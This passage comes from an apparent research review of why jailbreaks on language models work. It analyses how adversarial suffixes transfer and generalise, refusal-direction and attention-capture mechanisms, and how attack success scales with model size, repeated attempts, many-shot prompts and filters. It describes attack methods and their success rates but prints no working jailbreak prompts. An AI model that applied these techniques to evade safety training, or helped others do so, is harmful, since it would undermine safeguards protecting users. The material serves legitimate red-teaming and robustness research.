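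The distillation result is the strongest evidence of the four against the account from gaps in safety training. The student learned nothing about the teacher's refusals, but attacks found on it transferred better. The account might still explain this, because a student could learn from harmless answers how the teacher tends to begin a reply. If safety training affects only the first few tokens of a reply, attackers using that student might find suffixes that make the teacher begin the same way. No experiment has tested this.

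The same account does best at explaining a finding outside the table, the resistance of preference-optimised models to attack. Meade and colleagues found that models which had learned to refuse only from examples looked safe in ordinary tests, but adversarial suffixes easily jailbroke them. This fits the idea that safety training can cover plain requests and little else. But the finding is about how hard a model is to attack, not whether two models respond to the same attack in the same way. Image jailbreaks failed to transfer even though each model was easy to attack directly. Safety training also made no noticeable difference to how quickly an attack succeeded, so the failure to transfer must come from differences in how the models process images.

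The refusal-signal account fits everything in the table, partly because any transferred attack has to weaken refusal in the second model somehow. It also has some independent support. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reports that transfer correlates with how strongly the plain request activates refusal, and Ball and colleagues found that blocking one kind of jailbreak also blocks others. *One Leak Away* suggests that transferable prompts push representations out of the region where safety training has its effect. None of these findings identifies which models will share an attack. In the distillation experiment, the student's examples of refusal were all its own, so there is no obvious reason its refusal signal should have come to resemble the teacher's.

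The brittle-patterns account has best predicted how attacks transfer between text models. The shared-dimensions account is a close second and better explains the image failures. Safety training mainly determines how strong an attack must be once it pushes a model in the right direction. Researchers could test the two leading accounts against each other by training models of different widths on the same text and giving them the same safety training. If transfer depends on brittle patterns in the data, suffixes should transfer about as well between a wide and a narrow model as between two of equal width. They should transfer less well if it depends on shared dimensions, because the narrow model has to pack its features differently.

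## Why one attack works on many different requests

*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that a small share of suffixes optimised for one request also work on many others, though there is no obvious reason they should.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Suffixes therefore differ in how universal they are, and a good explanation should predict which ones work on more requests.

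### Movement along and across the refusal direction

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that predict when a suffix will work on a new request. They used 100 harmful requests and four chat models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they made 100 suffixes per request and tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 pairs. A language model judged the replies, and a person who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

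The researchers measured three quantities just before the reply, at the layer where the refusal direction best controls refusal. Let r be that direction, a the representation of the plain request, and b the representation of the same request with the suffix:

alignment with refusal = a · r

push away from refusal = a · r − b · r

shift at right angles = length of b − a, after removing the part along r

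In the earlier two-unit example, r is (0.8, −0.6) and the average harmful request is at (5, 1), so its alignment with refusal is 3.4. If a suffix moves the request to (3, 4), the alignment falls to 0, so the push is 3.4. The request's shift at right angles to r, measured along (0.6, 0.8), is 1.2.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change with each quantity. It gave each request and each suffix its own baseline, since some requests are easier to jailbreak than others and some suffixes are stronger. In the table, a coefficient of c means that increasing a quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^c when the other two quantities are at their averages. The last row gives the share of the variation in success that the measured quantities explain together.

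| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Shift at right angles | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

For Qwen, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21. This would raise a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) to about 53% (odds of 21 to 19). For Llama 3.2, the same increase would raise a 5% chance only to about 13%.

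Push predicts success in all four models and has the largest coefficient in three. Requests that start out more strongly aligned with refusal are harder to jailbreak, but the effect in Llama 3.2 is too small to distinguish from zero. On its own, alignment predicted success only in Vicuna, probably because a strong refusal signal has more room to drop, so suffixes tend to push those requests further. That would hide the effect of alignment until the regression holds push constant. Vicuna's very large coefficient may be somewhat misleading because Vicuna answers some harmful requests without any suffix, and the regression included those requests.

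These are correlations, and interventions meant to confirm them had small effects. When the researchers favored suffixes with more push in Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%, and favoring push more heavily lowered it to about 1%. They also reworded requests to change their alignment with refusal. The change in alignment explained about 1% of the variation in the change in success in Qwen (correlation −0.08) and about 3% in Llama 3.2 (correlation −0.18).

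### Requests with similar meanings

If a suffix depended on the topic of its original request, it should work best on requests with similar meanings. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured similarity in two ways, using the attacked model's activations and a separate model built to compare sentences. In every model they attacked, suffixes worked slightly more often on requests that were more similar to the original, but similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success on either measure. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of success by at most 1.9.

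This counts against a version of the safety-gap account in which each suffix exploits a gap in the model's training on one topic. It doesn't show that safety training covers all topics equally well. A request on a poorly covered topic would be vulnerable to suffixes made for any topic, and the regression would attribute that to the request's baseline vulnerability rather than to similarity. Some requests were much more vulnerable than others to suffixes in general. Wei and colleagues' account also stresses the form of a request more than its topic, so it roughly implies that meaning plays a weak role.

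Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen far more often than the reverse. A suffix's push predicted whether it would transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few suffixes transferred the other way for the regression to show a pattern. Llama 3.2 is harder to jailbreak, so a suffix that works on it may push more strongly than is needed to jailbreak Qwen.

### How suffixes capture attention

Attention may explain how a gibberish suffix weakens the refusal signal, which push and alignment leave unexplained. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a chat model's input ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these final tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma, the attacks failed almost every time. Blocking the suffix's other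 routes stopped them only occasionally.

The researchers next forced the model to begin its reply by agreeing to help. Blocking the same flow still stopped most of the attacks, so the suffix must do more than produce a compliant opening. In the opposite test, they copied the attention output at the final tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

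To compare suffixes, the researchers calculated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last of these tokens:

share = (c · t) / (t · t),

where t is the total output and c is the part that comes from the suffix, the request or another source. The shares add up to 1. If the total is (3, 4), the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request contributes (0, 1), the suffix's share is 21/25, or 84%, and the request's is 4/25, or 16%.

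In the upper half of Gemma's layers, optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the share of other added text, including a hand-written jailbreak. In successful attacks, the request's own share was very small. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's share and the number of requests it worked on was 0.55 at one of the later middle layers, but there was none at the first or last layers. The relationship also appeared among attempts the model refused, so attention capture isn't just a by-product of success.

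Interventions on attention changed success in the expected direction. Suffixes made to capture more attention worked on more requests on average in all three models tested. In Gemma, the average rose from 11% to 21%. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the final tokens cut success on a set of 1,500 jailbreak prompts from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, while scores on general tests fell by about two percentage points at most. Both results are better causal evidence than the small effects of intervening on push, but they cover only one family of suffixes and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

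Attention sinks are tokens, such as some punctuation marks, that draw far more attention than their content would suggest. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that adversarial suffixes tend to create them. Amplifying the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, while weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so an attack that worked 10% of the time would work 37.6% of the time after the largest increase and 1.6% after the largest reduction. The paper traces the effect to the refusal direction. The sinks change the activations slightly at each layer, and the changes add up until they suppress the refusal signal.

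A suffix may therefore weaken the refusal signal by capturing attention, which would help explain why the same suffix works on many requests. If little information about the request reaches the tokens where the model computes whether to refuse, the refusal signal will be weak whatever the request is about. The model can presumably still answer because the tokens of the reply can attend to the request directly.

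Evidence from other attacks is less consistent. *Attention Slipping* (2025) finds that attention to the harmful request falls during jailbreaks, and that two existing defences work to the extent that they restore it. But *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that wrapping harmful requests in readable text drew attention away from the request equally whether the model complied or refused. Switching off a few chosen attention heads reduced compliance, so compliance seems to depend on particular heads even where it doesn't depend on the overall amount of attention.

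In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) put the adversarial text before the request instead of after it. The attacks could still succeed, even though attention in most layers of Llama 2 stayed on the request. This suggests that attention capture may be less important when the adversarial text isn't at the end of the prompt. It doesn't directly contradict Ben-Tov and colleagues, because they measured attention from the tokens just before the reply, while Eddoubi and colleagues measured it from the reply's opening words.

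### Whether the refusal signal is the whole explanation

If only the refusal signal mattered, movement at right angles to it should make no difference after accounting for the push along it. When Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested this movement alone, larger shifts were associated with more successful attacks in all four models. Adding the other quantities to the regression removed much of this effect, presumably because suffixes that move the activations a long way in one direction also tend to move them in others. The remaining effect was positive in two models and negative in two.

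That is only weak evidence against a pure refusal-signal account. With 990,000 pairs, even small effects are statistically significant, and in three of the models this effect was less than a quarter the size of push's effect. In Llama 3.2 it was half the size, but the measured quantities also explained only 19% of the variation, so something else must matter in that model.

The measure is also crude, because it records how far a suffix moves the activations at right angles to the measured refusal direction, but not which way. One shift might weaken a second refusal direction, like those Coalson and Hong found, while another of the same length might make the model incoherent. The first shift would still suppress refusal, though not along the one direction the researchers measured.

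Readable jailbreaks pose a more serious problem for the account. *HARC* compares how three kinds of readable jailbreak affect the model's separate signals for harmfulness and refusal as it processes the prompt. A role-play prompt weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, and requests disguised as computer code weakened both. Prompts rewritten by an attacking language model reversed the harmfulness signal and succeeded even though they activated the refusal signal. This comes close to a jailbreak that works with the refusal signal at full strength, which would refute the simplest form of the account.

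Yu and colleagues found that rewritten prompts moved activations away from refusal. This may be compatible with the result in *HARC*, because Yu and colleagues used the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which probably mixes the two signals that *HARC* separates.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that the text of a jailbreak template strongly suppressed one group of attention heads but strongly activated another, which continued to register harm. If the suppressed heads are the ones that lead to refusal, one template might work on many requests without hiding the harm in any of them.

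### Universal patterns and the data

The brittle-patterns account implies that a universal attack should use patterns that predict the label across the whole data set. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested this on images by repeating Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment. A network trained on the relabelled images classified 74.5% of real photographs correctly when the alterations were fitted to individual images, but only 23.2% when they were universal, compared with 10% for guessing.

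Accuracy fell as each alteration had to work on more images. It was between 57% and 61% when one alteration was used for two to eight images, 34.3% for 16, and 19.1% for 256. Universal alterations also transferred less well to other networks than those fitted to individual images, which suggests that universal alterations use fewer of the patterns that networks share.

We would expect nearly the opposite if universality came from useful brittle patterns. Part of the gap may arise because repeating a few alterations gives the new network less variety to learn from, but that wouldn't explain the poorer transfer. The universal patterns were also easier for people to recognise when magnified. Some looked like bird or dog heads, and the most recognisable patches affected the network most.

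Results from text fit the account better. *FlipJev* (2026) tested suffixes on models that return a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no, about a document. One suffix per data set reversed the answer for 114 of 264 new documents, or 43%, while a neutral note reversed none. Eight of the nine suffixes contained a word for the negative answer, but further analysis found that the models didn't treat the suffixes as instructions. Wallace and colleagues' trigger words worked in a closely similar way and matched word counts in the training data, but *FlipJev* didn't trace its suffixes to training data. Because these attacks didn't have to overcome a refusal, gaps in safety training can't be the general reason that one text attack works on many inputs.

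On one of the data sets, the universal suffix reversed 63% of answers, while suffixes made for individual documents reversed only 5%. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues likewise found suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. The near-linear account predicts that a universal attack should usually be weaker on each input than one made for that input. These results show that current searches are far from perfect, but they don't refute the account, because a perfect search for a single input would do at least as well on that input as any universal attack.

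Some evidence also suggests that different suffixes activate some of the same features. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares lists of the features that each suffix activates most, using the same overlap ratio that Angell and colleagues used for neighbour lists. The ratio averaged 0.36 for pairs of suffixes and 0.09 for a suffix and random text. If each list had 100 features, two suffixes would share about 53, and a suffix and random text would share about 17. The overlap was higher for suffixes made on models from the same family.

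Different suffixes therefore seem to rely on some of the same features, which could help explain why a suffix made for one request works on another. But this result fits both the brittle-patterns and shared-dimensions accounts. The shared-dimensions account also requires those features to overlap with the ones that trigger refusal, which this experiment didn't test.

### Scoring the accounts

| Account | What it implies about universal attacks | Result |
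|---|---|---|
| High dimension and near-linearity | The same push works from many starting points | Supported, but the account doesn't say which push |
| Brittle patterns in the data | Universal attacks use patterns that predict the label across the data | Some support in text, evidence against in images |
| Features sharing dimensions | Suffixes activate features that overlap with refusal | Not tested directly |
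| Gaps in safety training | The form of the request matters more than its topic | Fits, but doesn't explain which suffixes are universal |
| Suppressed refusal signal | More push helps, and a stronger starting signal hinders | Push supported in four models, starting signal in three |

The refusal-signal account does best because it identifies a quantity that researchers can measure before the model replies and use to predict which suffixes will work on which requests. Huang and colleagues also suspect that universal suffixes switch off a general refusal mechanism rather than force one particular answer. The account has less of an advantage with readable jailbreaks, some of which appear to work while the refusal signal is active. Researchers could easily use the most universal suffixes to test the account's prediction about refusals unrelated to safety.

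The near-linear account comes second and explains why the same change can work on many different inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2014 that adversarial changes should carry over from one input to another because the direction of the change matters more than the starting point. For deep networks, they argued for this without testing one change on many images. Experiments on universal image patterns supported the conclusion two years later, and suffixes now support it in language models. The near-linear account doesn't identify refusal as the direction that matters, so the two accounts work better together than either does alone.

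The safety-gap account explains some of what these two leave out. If developers taught a model to refuse in much the same way on every topic, one signal would control every refusal, and one suffix could weaken them all. The simplest version of shallow safety training, in which an attack only has to get the model to start complying, fits the evidence less well, because blocking the suffix's influence on the final tokens stopped most attacks even when the model had already started to comply.

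## How success changes with model size and attacker effort

An attacker can put in more effort by searching longer for one good prompt, trying many different prompts, or writing a much longer prompt. All three usually raise the success rate, but for different reasons, and a larger model isn't equally well protected against each of them.

### Larger models without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes. The ten Pythia models, from an open family built for research, had 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the Qwen 2.5 models had 500 million to 14 billion. The researchers trained the models as classifiers on six tasks: recognising spam, telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, predicting which reply people judged more helpful, predicting which reply people judged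 more harmless, checking whether two passwords matched, and checking whether one word was longer than another.

An attack succeeded if adding a suffix changed the model's answer from right to wrong. This measure needs no judge, so it avoids the main weakness of most jailbreak studies.

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, optimised suffixes had a median success rate of almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and under 20% against the largest. On spam, they worked more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the models compared word lengths. Larger Qwen models were also more robust than smaller ones on some tasks but not on others.

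The same models followed different trends on different tasks, so neither width nor parameter count alone determines robustness. The law of robustness is compatible with this result because it only limits how smooth a model can be.

These classifiers had not learned to refuse anything, yet suffixes made them misclassify inputs. Language models can therefore be vulnerable to suffixes without any gap in safety training. Such gaps may make safety-trained models easier to jailbreak, but they can't be the general cause of this vulnerability.

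Howe and colleagues also tested safety-trained Qwen chat models on harmful requests and found that larger models were steadily more robust. They suggest that larger models learn more from each safety example, which would mean that size helps mainly by making safety training more effective. However, the comparison covers only one model family. The smallest models also refused far fewer requests before the attack, and the researchers counted only requests that a model had initially refused, so they tested the smaller models on a different set of requests.

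### More computation for attack and defence

Attack success changed much more regularly with attacker effort than with model size. It rose smoothly as the attacker searched longer, across models and kinds of attack. Attacks needed more search steps to succeed on larger Pythia models, but similar numbers on Qwen models of different sizes. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so larger models always took more compute to attack.

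Howe and colleagues next trained the classifiers adversarially, adding newly attacked examples in each round. On several tasks, attack success fell from over 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more computation in total.

Attackers still had the advantage at every model size tested. The researchers calculated how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time as the defender trained for longer. If the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. For example, if the computation an attacker needed grew as the defender's computation to the power 0.8, the attacker would need only 1.74 times as much when the defender doubled its own.

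The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large adversarially trained model would eventually require more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and it can fail if the attacker changes methods. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the researchers moved the adversarial text from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted the text when it was placed at the beginning.

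The last result looks much like mismatched generalization, since training protected the models only against attacks in a familiar position. Models trained to recognise spam evidently have the same weakness.

### Costly and cheap attacks

A success rate after a fixed number of attempts doesn't reflect how much computation each attempt takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how many arithmetic operations an attacker needs. It compares three kinds of attack: optimised suffixes, prompts rewritten by an attacking language model, and templates chosen at random from a set of eight based on Wei and colleagues' methods. Each cell below gives the average number of operations, in trillions, needed to succeed on half of the requests, followed by the success rate after ten steps. The targets are Qwen 2.5 chat models.

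| Parameters | Optimised suffix | Rewriting by a language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 / 99% | 15.5 / 99% | 8.2 / 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 / 81% | 33.9 / 97% | 13.4 / 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 / 73% | 38.9 / 97% | 22.8 / 94% |

The suffix attack took 20 times as much effort on the largest model as on the smallest, while the templates took only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that require a lot of effort but hardly at all against those that require little.

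Part of this contrast comes from measuring effort in compute. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each step of a suffix search takes roughly 15 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to fool. A template attempt also involves running a judge whose size stays the same, so its total compute would rise more slowly. Comparing success rates after ten steps avoids this problem and supports a weaker form of the conclusion, since the rates fell by 26 percentage points for suffixes and only 5 for templates.

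Training made a larger difference than size. The study also tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at four successive stages of training. Templates worked on 100% of requests to the base version, 50% after training on example conversations, 67% after preference optimisation, and 90% after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Later training apparently weakened protection that earlier training had added, which fits the idea of competing objectives.

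Extra safety training can also help against one attack and hurt against another. In a version of Qwen3 4B trained to resist adversarial prompts in ordinary language, the success rate of rewritten prompts fell from 98% to 75%, but that of suffixes rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which contained nothing like a gibberish suffix. That would explain why the training failed to help against suffixes, but not why suffixes succeeded more often after it.

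Success also depends on how capable the attacker's model is. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, using attacks that imitate human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A more capable target may therefore resist today's attackers but become vulnerable when they obtain better models. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* finds that attacks using readable prompts are more efficient than optimisation. Success rises quickly with computation at first and then levels off.

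### Trying again and again

An attacker can spend more effort most simply by sending many slightly different versions of the same request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made random changes to the spelling and capitals of 159 harmful requests and tried up to 10,000 versions of each. At least one version worked for 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request to Claude worked 0.6% of the time. People reviewed every response that an automatic judge flagged as a jailbreak.

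The researchers found that success approximately followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = c × N^−b,

where N is the number of attempts and c and b are constants fitted for each model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success rose from 41% after 100 attempts to 78% after 10,000. The left side therefore fell from 0.89 to 0.25, which makes b about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides the left side by about 1.9, so 100,000 attempts should succeed on roughly 88% of requests.

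Hughes and colleagues used results from 1,000 attempts to predict success after 10,000, and were wrong by 4.4 percentage points on average. They tended to underestimate success on the models that turned out to be easiest to jailbreak.

After 500 attempts, randomly altered text had succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the unaltered request, depending on the model. But when the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Much of the method's success seems to come from drawing many varied samples until one happens to work.

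### Why the curve is nearly a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law is puzzling. If each attempt at a request has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. In the data from Hughes and colleagues, they found that the chance of failure did fall exponentially for each individual request.

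The power law appears only in the average across requests, because some are much harder than others. Suppose half of all requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, a sixteenth have 0.01%, and the remaining sixteenth have 0.001%. The table gives the expected share of failures.

| Attempts | One request with a 1% chance | Average over all requests |
|---|---|---|
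| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | almost zero | 8.0% |
| 100,000 | almost zero | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | almost zero | 0.0003% |

Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, the average failure rate halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. Attacks on the easy requests succeed early, so the average then depends on progressively harder ones. By 100,000 attempts, almost all the remaining failures come from the hardest group, and from then on the average also falls exponentially.

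The calculation does not depend on why an attempt succeeds. The random changes could add up along a harmful direction, introduce a brittle pattern, activate overlapping features, take the request outside the range of safety training, or weaken the refusal signal. Any of these would give the same table if it produced the same spread of difficulty.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found the same power law without any attacker, when small Pythia models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears in the average if and only if the number of very hard requests follows a matching power law. One version of Llama 3 didn't fit the usual pattern because every request to it succeeded within the allowed attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

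### Competing formulas for repeated attempts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the chances of success vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still fail after N attempts is then approximately proportional to N^−b. The exponent b depends on how many requests are very hard, and a smaller b means the attacker progresses more slowly.

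Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts at each request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that assumed each request's observed success rate was its true rate. The simpler method does badly because, when all 100 attempts at a request fail, it predicts that no further attempt will succeed. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate after 1,000 attempts was 75.2%. Feng and colleagues predicted 74.3%, and the simpler method predicted 63.4%.

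The spread of difficulty can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text were less successful than suffixes written by a specially trained model on the first attempt, but more successful by the 15th.

A single Beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack that worked almost every time on one group of requests and only rarely on a long tail of others, a pattern the distribution couldn't represent.

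Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose that a strong attack changes the form of the curve. They give the share of requests that still fail after N attempts as approximately

C × N^−ν × e^(−μN),

where C, ν and μ are constants. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is close to zero and only the power law remains. If the attack gives even the safest request a real chance of success, the exponential part takes over. Suppose the safest request still has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt. Then μ is about 0.01, and after 1,000 attempts the exponential part alone reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 23,000.

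Halder and colleagues saw this faster growth when they added adversarial text to requests to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A stronger commercial GPT model roughly followed the power law even under attack. A suffix that weakened refusal on every request could produce the faster growth, but so could any other mechanism that left no request nearly safe.

### Biroli's barrier model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, questions whether there is a true power law at all. The model treats a jailbreak as escape over a barrier, by analogy with a particle that random motion occasionally carries over a hill. The chance that one reply to one altered request is harmful is

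p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T)).

Here α is a fixed barrier that belongs to the request, η is an extra barrier that depends on how the request was altered, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. If α is 2, η is 1 and T is 1, then p is e^−3, or about 5%. For another version of the same request with an η of 4, p is only 0.25%. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers only the extra barrier, which increases these chances to 8.2% and 1.8%.

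Five parameters describe how the barriers vary in a given language model. The first two are the average and spread of α across requests. Each request also has a number that sets how high η tends to be, and the next two parameters are the average and spread of that number on a logarithmic scale. The fifth is the correlation between that number and α.

Biroli fitted these parameters using 100 altered versions of each request, then predicted results for 10,000. For two Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the predicted share of requests that still failed was typically off by a factor of about 1.23. Feng and colleagues' formula was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

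This extrapolation is less impressive than it sounds because the fit used more replies than the result it predicted, although they came from far fewer versions of the request. For each request, Biroli fitted the formula to 30,000 replies, 300 for each of 100 versions, and tested it on one reply to each of 10,000 versions. Changing the temperature is a better test of the formula itself. Parameters fitted at one temperature also predicted success at four others, with errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than when temperature affected both barriers.

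If success followed a true power law, its exponent would stay constant. In Biroli's data, it rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. The barrier model predicts this rise because it implies fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. Over a limited range of attempts, the curve can still look like a power law.

Biroli also thinks the exponential growth that Halder and colleagues reported may come from testing too few requests. With a finite list, the hardest request eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, as the hardest group did in the table above. In Biroli's data, the change came later when the list was longer. But most of these experiments added random noise to the model's input vectors, and none used optimised suffixes, so they don't rule out that suffixes really change the curve.

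The fitted barriers do not measure real harm. In a blind check of responses from the smaller Qwen model, people agreed with only 14% of the jailbreaks flagged by the main judge, compared with 79% for a second judge. Biroli repeated the analysis with the second judge and with responses that both judges flagged. The barrier model still predicted better than the alternatives, though the size of the barriers changed.

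Biroli trained a probe to predict how well different versions of a request would work, using the model's activations at the end of the altered request, before any reply. The probe explained 69% of the variation. This fits the refusal-signal account, in which the outcome depends largely on the model's state before it starts to answer. But because the probe was trained to predict success, it may have used information other than refusal.

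### Many examples in one prompt

Many-shot attacks put the extra effort into a single prompt. The attacker fills it with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and adds the real request at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models they compared give undesirable answers on a personality test.

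The attack also followed a power law:

average of −log(probability of the harmful answer) = C × n^−b + K,

where n is the number of examples and C, b and K are constants. Although this looks like the law for repeated attempts, it measures something else. Repeated attempts give the attacker more chances, while extra examples raise the chance that a single reply will be harmful.

Anil and colleagues found similar laws when models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples in the prompt. They therefore suspect that the attack uses the model's general ability to learn from examples. The attack was more effective on larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, which learned faster and needed fewer examples before giving harmful answers.

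Ordinary safety training raised the number of examples needed but did not slow the learning. Suppose C is 10, b is 0.5 and K is zero. The probability of a harmful answer is then 0.0045% with one example and 37% with 100. If safety training doubles C, the probability with one example falls by a factor of about 22,000, but the attacker can get back to 37% with 400 examples. To stop the attack at every length, training would have to reduce b almost to zero.

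This partly agrees with Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which also implies that a much rarer behaviour takes only a modestly longer prompt to elicit. But under their assumptions, the left side of the formula should fall exponentially once the examples outweigh the model's initial tendency to behave well. The measured fall was slower, though averaging over requests of different difficulty could have hidden an exponential fall, as it does with repeated attempts.

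Later results are less regular. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Attack success often peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. For Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler text could work.

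Models can't be learning from filler text to comply with harmful requests. Mismatched generalization could explain their compliance, because safety training may contain few very long prompts. But Kim and colleagues usually combined the long text with an instruction that encouraged bad behaviour. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was near its maximum length.

*PANDAS* (2025) likewise finds that adding more examples doesn't always make the attack more successful against newer models with about 8 billion parameters. It suggests that developers may have trained these models against many-shot attacks of particular lengths, which would leave them less protected against attacks of other lengths. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defence that adds one optimised safe example to the prompt. Its theory treats examples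 in the prompt as having an effect similar to further training, which the paper describes as an approximation.

Attackers can also combine kinds of effort. When Hughes and colleagues added many-shot examples to their randomly altered requests, the number of attempts needed to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

### Models and the filters around them

Developers often place filters around a model to check or change its inputs and outputs. A filter can make a system much harder to jailbreak without making the model itself more robust. Rylan Schaeffer, who co-authored the many-shot study, reports that modifying prompts reduced the attack's success from 61% to 2% in one case, while further training only raised the number of examples required.

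Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of getting a harmful answer from the model and a 5% chance of getting past a filter. If the two chances are independent, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. Halving either chance, by improving the model or the filter, would reduce this to 1.5%, so you couldn't tell from the overall success rate which one had improved.

The same problem affects expert time, the number of hours a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak for a deployed system. It is a useful measure of practical security because it includes every obstacle the tester has to get past. But an increase from two hours to twenty could come entirely from a new filter, and the time could fall again when testers get better attacking models, even if the target hasn't changed. To learn how well the model itself resists attack, testers would have to record the time with the filters on and off.

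Several scaling studies have tried to test models without separate safety filters. Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional filter on Google's Gemini models, and Kim and colleagues left out most commercial models because they couldn't remove the filters. Defences trained into a model can also make repeated attempts less effective. After 10,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues had jailbroken an undefended Llama model on 94% of requests and a specially defended one on 52%.

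### The verdict on scaling

The table below leaves out the power law for repeated attempts because it favors none of the accounts. "Predicted" and "Fits" mean the same as in the comparison of transfer results.

| Account | Classifiers stay vulnerable as they grow | Adversarial training preserves ordinary accuracy | Templates work at every size tested | Many-shot attacks work better on larger models |
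|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dimension and near-linearity | Fits | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Brittle patterns in the data | Predicted | Counts against | Fits | No prediction |
| Features sharing dimensions | Fits | Counts against | No prediction | No prediction |
| Gaps in safety training | Can't explain | No prediction | Predicted | Predicted |
| Suppressed refusal signal | Can't explain | No prediction | Fits | No prediction |

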